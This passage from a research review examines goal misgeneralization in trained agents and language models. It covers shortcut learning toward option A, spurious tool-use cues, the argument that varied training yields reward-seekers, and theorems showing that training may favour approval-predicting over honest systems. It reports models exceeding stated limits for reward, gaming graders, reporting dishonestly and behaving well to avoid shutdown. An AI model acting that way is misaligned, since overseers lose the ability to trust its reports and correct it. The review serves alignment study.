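The order of training may also have helped the models learn the shortcut. In the first stage they wrote only a letter, in the second they wrote the letter before their reasoning, and in the third they wrote the reasoning first. For most of the schedule, they therefore had to choose a letter before writing any reasoning, which makes it harder to solve the problem but not to choose A. Nobody has yet run the experiment with the third stage alone.

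### Right reasoning, wrong letter

Many of the models could still do the maths. In one test question, the biased Qwen2.5-3B model had to find how much more one juice box cost than another. It worked out that 11 − 9 = 2, which was option D, but answered A.

Mishra and colleagues call this reasoning-answer decoupling and measured it in two ways. A numeric check compared the last number in the reasoning with the right answer, and another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged whether the reasoning supported the right solution. The table shows the percentage of test questions where the reasoning passed but the model chose the wrong option. The last column is for biased models after further training on shuffled positions.

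| Model | Measure | Shuffled training | A always right | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Numeric | 0.2 | 28.6 | 17.8 |
| | Judge | 11.4 | 42.7 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Numeric | 0.0 | 19.3 | 0.0 |
| | Judge | 5.7 | 65.9 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Numeric | 0.5 | 15.6 | 1.2 |
| | Judge | 2.2 | 29.1 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Numeric | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| | Judge | 2.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |

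The two measures differ so much for Qwen2.5-3B that the true rate is uncertain. The judge may report decoupling too often, since it did so for 31% of answers from the smallest Gemma model even after shuffled training. But for the first three models in the table, both measures rose sharply when A was always right.

This is better evidence of intact capability than CoinRun offers, because the model often writes out the right answer just above its wrong choice. In CoinRun, researchers had to infer from a short period of retraining that the agent could have reached the coin. The behaviour also fits a model that has learned to write whatever the grader accepts, because the accepted answer in training was always A.

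### Transfer and retraining

The preference for A spread to questions unlike those in training. On 50 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time on average after biased training, compared with 27% after shuffled training. In one run of Qwen2.5-3B, the rate went from 34% to 82%. These shifts are too large to attribute to chance, even with only 50 questions.

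The researchers also asked the models to choose a career, with killing people for money as option A and honest work as option B. The biased Qwen2.5-1.5B model chose killing in 84% of 50 samples, compared with 4% for the original model. When the researchers swapped the options, the biased model never chose killing, so it had kept a preference for a position rather than acquired one for violence. Most of the larger models almost never chose killing in either order.

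Mishra and colleagues then gave the biased models another 200 training steps with shuffled positions. On the maths questions, some models recovered almost fully and others kept part of the habit. The habit was more persistent outside maths. Two retrained runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions, compared with 72–80% before retraining. The retrained model still chose killing in 70% of samples. A designer who checked only the maths scores could conclude too early that retraining had worked. Longer retraining, or retraining on more subjects, might have worked better.

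### Cues that mean something

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested cues that carry meaning, unlike the letter A, which has no meaning that connects it with being right. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions, where a web search helps, and 500 maths problems, where running Python code helps. In one run, every factual question had a label that looked like an entry in a web index, and no maths problem did.

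They then put the label on maths problems, which didn't need a web search. The model searched the web on 40.1% of GSM8K problems with the label and 0.9% without it. On a harder set of problems, the rates were 22.6% and 2.7%.

In the reverse experiment, labels that suggested computer code accompanied the maths problems in training, but they later made the model run little more code on factual questions. One reason could be that the model hardly improved at maths during training, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. But when the researchers attached the code labels to the factual questions instead, the labels raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 percentage points. So a cue seems to have worked only when the model was learning to use the tool well and the cue's meaning suited that tool. Yang and colleagues trained only one model per condition, so the smaller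 differences could be chance.

The conclusion that skill with a tool makes a model more vulnerable to shortcuts seems to conflict with the larger Qwen models' resistance to choosing A. Both results may be consistent if vulnerability depends on how much a model improves during training. GRPO has little to strengthen in a model that already succeeds, and the same may be true of a model that makes no progress. No experiment has tested this explanation.

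Yang and colleagues also varied the reliability of a cue, a request to put the final answer inside tags. When the request accompanied only factual questions in training, it later raised searches on the harder maths problems by 21.7 points. The increase was still 11.7 points when maths problems made up 20% of the training questions with the request, but it disappeared at 30%. In CoinRun, moving the coin from its usual place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced misgeneralization.

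The counterexamples here were probably weaker, because a model that makes a pointless search can ignore the result and still answer correctly, whereas an agent that runs past a coin loses the reward. When the researchers subtracted reward for every tool call that a second language model classified as unnecessary, the effect of the cues almost disappeared.

Meaning also mattered in a study of images. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that handles both images and text to rate image quality. They added a line of text that agreed with human ratings for about 90% of the training images, then reversed or removed it in testing. The table shows how closely the model's ranking of the images matched the human one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

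| Added text | Agrees with ratings | Reversed | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter A or B | 0.843 | 0.799 | 0.821 |
| A neutral sentence, written eight times or once | 0.891 | 0.594 | 0.827 |
| A claim that the source is good or bad | 0.881 | −0.027 | 0.781 |
| A preliminary rating of 4.5 or 1.5 | 0.878 | −0.011 | 0.760 |

Models trained with the same text shuffled at random scored between 0.814 and 0.825 in every test. Even the meaningless cues influenced the ratings, but the cues that described quality influenced them far more.

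Before any reinforcement learning, changing the preliminary rating from 1.5 to 4.5 already raised the model's own rating of the same image by an average of 0.82 points. Training in which this hint was usually right increased the effect to 1.37 points, and training with shuffled hints reduced it to almost zero. A feature's meaning may therefore partly determine how much a language model relies on it, as size and colour did for networks trained from scratch.

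### Instructions that never changed

A language model can be told in its prompt that a rule has changed, whereas the CoinRun agent could not be told that the coin had moved. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt stated the current rule each time.

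Training the model to imitate worked solutions lowered its success under the new rule from 11.5% to 3.4%. Reinforcement learning, after an initial phase of imitation, raised it to 15.0%. The old rule had been constant in both kinds of training, so the training method affected how strongly the model kept following it.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, looked into why imitation failed. They trained models on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, always using the words up, down, left and right for the moves. One model solved 98% of puzzles, but it solved none when the prompt gave the moves new names, such as 1 for up. The researchers then tested it with a prompt that gave the new names and a game that accepted only the old words. The model solved 93% of these puzzles, which showed that it had kept its skill and was ignoring the instruction.

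During training, the list of moves was the same in every prompt, so the model did not need to read it. Unusually, this constancy stopped a feature that the designers cared about from affecting the model's decisions. When Lin and colleagues used random words for the moves in training, the model solved 84–92% of puzzles with unfamiliar names.

A model trained by reinforcement learning with the fixed words did better than plain imitation, solving 55–76% with new names and 90% with the old ones. But it also wrote out its reasoning, and models that imitated written reasoning solved 22–80%, so reinforcement learning may explain only part of the improvement.

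A model can learn to break a stated rule when doing so earns more reward. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a model on tasks with explicit limits, such as a maximum number of calls to an outside service. Exceeding the limit earned more reward in a quarter of the training tasks. After training, the model exceeded the limit and gained reward by doing so in 97.9% of attempts on one such task. This is a different problem from a spurious constant because the fault lay in the reward.

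### Keys that open nothing

Arghal and colleagues found that the language model GPT-OSS-20B was weakly attracted to useless keys. Their experiment involved no training, so it did not create this attraction. The model could also use keys properly, fetching the key and reaching the goal in every run where a locked door blocked the way.

The researchers also built mazes with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, while an agent with no preference between the routes would pick it up in about half. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% in matching mazes without a key, but with about 100 runs of each kind, that difference could easily be due to chance.

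The original keys-and-chests agent learned to value keys from the game's rewards. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that GPT-OSS-20B brought its attraction to keys from earlier training. If so, the attraction reflects a pattern in data that the experimenters didn't choose or control. Stating the goal in the prompt didn't always suppress the attraction. Calling the same object a spoon would test the conjecture. If the model went out of its way for spoons as often as for keys, the attraction would have little to do with what keys usually do.

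## Does staying constant in training make a feature the agent's goal?

Each agent discussed so far trained in one game or on a few kinds of question, where a feature such as a wall or a letter could stay correlated with reward throughout training. Training in constantly changing environments would break most of these correlations. Some writers on AI safety conclude that a capable agent trained this way would end up with whatever goal led to reward in every environment, and that this goal would most likely be reward itself.

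### Why varied training might leave only reward

*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, an online essay, makes a strong form of the argument. A wrapper-mind is a mind in which one fixed goal governs everything else. In the essay's scenario, training moves an agent between environments so varied that it often meets situations unlike any before. Any habit, such as running right, or collection of habits is a proxy for reward, and in at least one environment the proxy will stop matching reward. The agent does badly there, and training weakens the habit. To do well in unfamiliar situations, the agent needs a way to work out new habits on the spot, and these will work reliably only if they aim at reward. Pursuing any other goal takes time and resources, so training gradually removes that goal, and does so faster the more it distracts the agent.

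Reward has an advantage over a wall or a coin as a possible goal for the agent. Training strengthens whatever led to reward, so designers can't separate reward from what gets strengthened, even if they vary everything else.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives a more cautious version. It treats training as a selection process, in which a tendency gains influence if the behaviour it causes earns reward. A model may enter a new training environment with no suitable habit but a good idea of what would score well there. Training then strengthens its general tendency to seek high scores. But if developers calculate reward in only a handful of ways, a set of separate motives, one for each way, could score just as well.

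*Physics of RL* turns this reasoning into a toy model. On each attempt at a task, an AI system either reasons about how its work will earn reward or relies on a skill specific to that task. Both routes can eventually reach a perfect score, and practice in one environment partly carries over to others. Suppose, as an invented example, that practice at reasoning about reward in one environment counts for 1% as much in every other, while task-specific practice doesn't carry over at all. With 101 environments, the other 100 together add as much practice at reasoning about reward (100 × 1%) as each environment provides itself, so this general skill improves twice as fast as it would in a single environment, while the task-specific skills improve no faster.

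In the simulations, reward-seeking became dominant once there were enough environments, as long as it gave better scores on average and carried over at least as well as the specific skills. It needed more environments when it was rarer at the start. The post lists some of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that task-specific practice doesn't help a system that reasons about reward. It also notes that reward-seeking might never appear, even with endless training, because a system could in principle memorize a good action for every situation.

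A commenter on *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* disputes nearly every step of the essay. An agent might want something that merely accompanies reward. If it is clever enough, it will earn as much as an agent that wants reward, so training can't select between them. The agent might also learn from new environments what earns reward without changing what it wants. And if defenders of the argument can blame every counterexample on too little variety, the argument becomes circular, because "enough variety" then means enough to produce a reward-seeker.

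The essay's author replies that the agent's goal should at least get closer to reward as variety grows, but expects real training to fall short of the ideal and leave the agent with a proxy. The commenter doubts that the ideal is relevant if reaching it takes, say, a trillion episodes.

The charge of circularity seems right for the idealized argument. A version that experiments can test has to predict what limited training does, and it needs three claims:

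- Agents lose their attachment to features that vary.
- Agents keep their attachment to features that stay constant.
- People can name in advance the constant feature that an agent will pursue.

### Do agents drop what varies?

Agents often lose the habit of following a constant feature once it varies, as the CoinRun and dish maze agents did after training with a small share of varied levels. But the corner-seeking mice, the shield collectors in Monster Gridworld and some of the language models that favoured option A kept much of their old habit after similar variation.

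Agents that Brown and Young trained in two stages kept attractions from the first stage that did not reduce their reward in the second, so they did not simply pursue the last goal they trained on.

Variation therefore weakens an attraction only if the agent loses reward by following it. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* allows for this by making the strength of the correction depend on how much a goal distracts the agent. But then a goal that distracts the agent only slightly could survive a very long training run.

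### Do agents keep what stays constant?

In CoinRun, the coin was as constant in training as the wall and the rightward direction, but hiding the coin made almost no difference to the agent's reward. Most agents that trained on a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line, so they followed the constant colour rather than the constant shape. The language model that learned a box-pushing puzzle ignored the list of moves in its prompt because the list had never changed.

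Removing a feature that stayed constant in training can also have no visible effect on the agent. The agent from *Understanding RL Vision* still ran to the end of levels that lacked the grey squares it had trained with.

Training can't correct an agent for relying on a feature that stays constant, but that constancy doesn't give the agent a reason to pursue the feature. Shah and colleagues point out that many conditions stay fixed while any AI system trains. For instance, there is no major world war, clean water is cheap in developed countries, and quantum computers haven't replaced classical ones. They warn that if such a condition changed, a few powerful systems might fail, and their failures could create unfamiliar conditions for other systems. That concern is reasonable, but these failures wouldn't require any system to have cheap water as a goal, because a system's behaviour can depend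 on a condition it does nothing to bring about.

### A guide that was never wrong

An agent that can see its own reward is a better test of the idea that reward survives as the goal. DeepMind researchers built one to study how an agent can learn by watching someone else. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) introduced it, and *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) gives the full rules of its game.

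The agent moves through a simulated 3D landscape with obstacles and coloured spheres. It has to visit the spheres in a repeating order, but it isn't told the order, which changes from episode to episode. It earns 1 point for the first sphere it enters and for each correct sphere after that, and loses 1 point for each wrong one. It can follow the order in either direction, so with five spheres, a random guess at the whole order is right one time in 12.

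In training, a scripted guide visited the spheres in a correct order, vanishing and reappearing at random. The agent had a memory, and its observations included the reward it had just received. It got no reward for following the guide, but it was also trained to predict the guide's position. A similar agent trained without this prediction task scored nothing in the game.

Training varied the layout, the correct order, the size and bumpiness of the terrain, the density of obstacles and the guide's speed. Most of these ranges widened as training went on. The guide always followed the correct order.

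To measure how much the agent learned from the guide, the researchers used

$$CT=\frac12\cdot\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}+\frac12\cdot\frac{A_{\text{half}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E},$$

where $E$ is the guide's score and the other terms are the agent's scores with the guide present throughout ($A_{\text{full}}$), for the first half only ($A_{\text{half}}$) or not at all ($A_{\text{solo}}$). An agent that doesn't use the guide gets a value near 0. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing matches the guide's score when it is present throughout and gets half of it when it leaves halfway, so its value is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. An agent that also remembers the order gets a value near 1.

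The trained agent followed the guide and could continue in the same order after the guide left. In 1,000 trials, the guide demonstrated one of the two correct directions, and every cycle the agent completed went in the direction it had seen.

Shah and colleagues then paired this agent with a guide that always went to a wrong sphere next. They tested each kind of guide with 100 random seeds, in landscapes 32 metres square with five spheres. The agent followed the wrong guide and did worse than it would have by moving at random. Under the game's rules, an agent that follows this guide perfectly for ten sphere visits earns 1 point on the first and loses 1 on each of the other nine, for a total of −8. Following a correct guide for ten visits earns 10.

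Every loss appeared in the agent's observations. The agent could have stopped the losses by keeping away from the spheres, without knowing the right order. (An agent trained in this game with no guide at all had learned to do just that.)

The original researchers had seen similar behaviour. In one episode, the guide followed a wrong order for the first half and then vanished, and the agent kept repeating that order alone. In another, the guide followed the right order for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong one, and the agent still followed it. Bhoopchand and colleagues find the first result unsurprising, because the agent had met only near-perfect guides in training. They suggest training with varied guides, including some that make mistakes or have different aims, so that an agent learns which ones to follow.

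### What the agent did with its reward

In training, a correct sphere always brought reward and the guide was always right. When the guide was later wrong, the agent kept following it. So an agent that can see its reward doesn't necessarily make reward its goal, even if its training varies a great deal in other ways.

The experiment didn't give the two constants an equal chance, though, because the extra prediction task had taught the network to attend to the guide and there was no such task for its reward.

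The way the training varied also favoured following the guide. In a simpler version of the game, with four spheres in a small, flat world, the agent learned to follow the guide, then to remember the order, and finally to find the order by trial and error. By then it no longer needed a guide, and it collected points more efficiently than the guide did. But when the researchers let the world grow whenever the agent was benefiting a lot from the guide, the guide stayed useful and the agent never reached the last stage.

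In this case, more varied worlds helped preserve the proxy, which poses a difficulty for the argument in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*. A defender could reply that the training lacked the relevant kind of variety, since the guide was never wrong. That is true, but the missing variety is easier to identify once the agent has failed.

A more charitable reading is that the agent wanted reward but had never learned that a guide could be wrong. Once it was skilled, it would seldom have lost points while following a guide in training, and any losses would have come from its own mistakes. The episode in which the guide went wrong halfway counts against this reading. By then the agent had earned reward with the correct order, and its memory was good enough to continue without the guide. But this was a single episode, and nobody has reported how often this happens.

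The researchers also found a unit in the agent's memory that became active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, whether or not the sphere earned reward. This is consistent with an agent that tracks its route more than its score, but the rest of the network may still have tracked reward.

The experiment didn't test whether a system that understands its own training would pursue reward. This agent received reward as one more number in its observations, and nothing suggests it had any concept of being graded. The arguments for reward-seeking are about systems that can work out what will score well in a task they have never seen. *Physics of RL* mentions language models in which reasoning about reward emerged naturally during training. The CoinRun agent could not have done this, since it saw only the screen, not its reward.

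### Can anyone name the constant in advance?

It is easy to find a constant feature that fits an agent's behaviour after it has failed, but harder to predict which feature it will follow. Agents that differed only in their random seed varied in whether they went for a red line or a green one, and the actor and critic of a single CoinRun network followed different constant features. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their account can't predict whether training will produce the intended goal or another one. Langosco and colleagues warn that if complex tasks are full of proxies, it may be very hard to predict what objectives trained systems will have.

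Often more than two goals fit the training data. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. Alice hates stops and mildly dislikes high prices and night flights. In both training examples she takes the only non-stop flight, which is also at night and costs more than at least one alternative. An assistant that gives each flight −1 per unit of price, −5 per stop and −3 for flying at night would make the same choices as Alice. So would a second assistant that uses +1, −5 and +2, or one that uses any of countless other sets of weights. If there were several non-stop flights, the second assistant would book an expensive night flight, the worst of them for Alice.

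Brown and Young's model predicted agents' preferences from their training history, even for types of history it had not been fitted to. But it needed data from many similar agents to learn, for example, that networks pick up crosses easily, a fact that the constancy of a feature would not have revealed.

Even reward is hard to single out as a model's goal, because several closely related goals usually lead to the same behaviour in ordinary training. A model might want to get a high score from the grader, to have a high number recorded in the log files, or to be the version that the developers deploy. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make these other goals plausible.

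These goals can lead to different behaviour later. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of developers who test a model by credibly offering it high reward for harmful behaviour. A model that wants reward will accept, even if it knows the developers will then try to train the tendency away. A model that wants to keep its influence after deployment will refuse, and so look safer in the test. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive.

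The outcome may also depend on chance events early in training. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates how the solution a model learns can depend on which strategies it happens to try first. Asking the model afterwards may not reveal what goal it learned. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that reasons at such length about what its testers want that the text fits almost any interpretation of its motives.

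### Honest answers and approved answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general result about training that fits two goals equally well. Let $U$ be the goal that training rewards, $\tilde U$ another goal, and $\mathcal S$ the set of situations available for training. Training is *ambiguous* between the two goals if the same policies are best for both in every training situation:

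$$\arg\max_{\pi}\mathbb E_{\sigma}^{\pi}[U]=\arg\max_{\pi}\mathbb E_{\sigma}^{\pi}[\tilde U]\qquad\text{for every }\sigma\in\mathcal S.$$

Suppose that in some situation outside training, every policy that is best for $\tilde U$ does very badly at $U$. Suppose also that an agent behaves perfectly for $U$ in all the training situations and perfectly for $\tilde U$ everywhere else. If a training method might produce any agent that is perfect in training, it might produce this one.

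The proof shows much the same thing as the table of CoinRun levels at the start. The result is more interesting when Friedl and colleagues apply it to honesty. They consider an AI system that answers questions about things its developers can't observe directly. The developers want the system to report what it believes, but their feedback can only reflect what an evaluator judges to be true.

Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 programs as correct or faulty and is right every time. A skilled system that reports its own beliefs scores 1,000, and so does one that predicts the engineer's verdict. Their answers differ only when a program has a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice, in which case the honest system reports the fault and the other calls the program correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that even if evaluations are always right in training, a training method that doesn't favor one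 perfect performer over another may produce the system that predicts verdicts.

The problem is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes that a system can learn. Suppose the engineer always misses one type of fault that occurs in 10 of the 1,000 programs. The honest system now scores 990, and the system that predicts verdicts still scores 1,000. A second theorem states that in such cases every system that performs perfectly by the evaluator's standard is dishonest.

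Truth and approval both stay constant in training if the evaluator never errs, but errors leave only approval constant, because the reward depends directly on approval. More varied programs would therefore make things worse if they led the engineer to make more predictable mistakes.

The first theorem assumes that training is indifferent. Real training methods strongly favour some equally good solutions over others, as the experiments with colour and shape showed. A method that produced an honest system 999 times in 1,000 would still not guarantee honesty, so the theorem does not show how likely a dishonest system is. The theorem also covers only methods that evaluate a system by its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers could instead use feedback based on what happens inside the network.

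Shah and colleagues describe a more threatening form of the same ambiguity. A system might do its task as intended, or it might pursue some other goal and behave well so that its developers don't shut it down. Both systems would behave identically in training. The theorem does not imply that the threatening case is more likely than the harmless one.

### From small games to larger systems

Most of the agents in these experiments were small networks that began with random weights. Large language models start with much more knowledge, but some still learned to choose option A whatever the question. A knowledgeable model can also recognize goals that a small agent can't, such as satisfying its grader.

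Earlier training can also prevent a model from finding the behaviour that would get the most reward. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning certain ways of cheating for reward, because they never tried them. A prediction based only on what gets rewarded will be wrong for these models. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misaligned behaviour of current models as still "somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like an effort to do well in training and evaluations. This trend gives some support to the argument from constancy, but faulty rewards could also produce a tendency to seek high scores.

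Another objection is that the researchers chose one or two misleading features and arranged for agents to find them. Shah and colleagues accept that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples are little evidence of how often such failures happen. But nobody designed the cultural transmission agent to follow wrong guides. The same kind of error has also appeared in medical software. One program was more likely to classify a skin lesion as malignant if the picture included a ruler. Another was more likely to find pneumonia in X-rays from hospitals whose patients were in worse health.

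These cases show that misleading constants and near-constants arise without anyone planting them. They don't show how often this happens, because researchers tend to notice and report only the failures. A real training set has a huge number of constant features, and most of them probably never affect what a system pursues.

Preferring a colour is also very different from having an aim such as being helpful or gaining approval. "Follow the guide" is somewhat more abstract than a colour preference, because the agent did it in landscapes it had never seen, with a different route each time. Language models relied on a cue more or less strongly depending on its meaning, so results about colours and walls may not apply to features that a model understands.

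Shah and colleagues offer one possible example with an abstract aim. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting when a user asked. If most of the questions in its training were innocent, an informative answer would nearly always have been right, and the model may have learned to be informative whatever the question. But the people who rated its answers in training were told to put helpfulness before harmlessness. They may have preferred answers like this one, in which case the model was doing what its training had rewarded.
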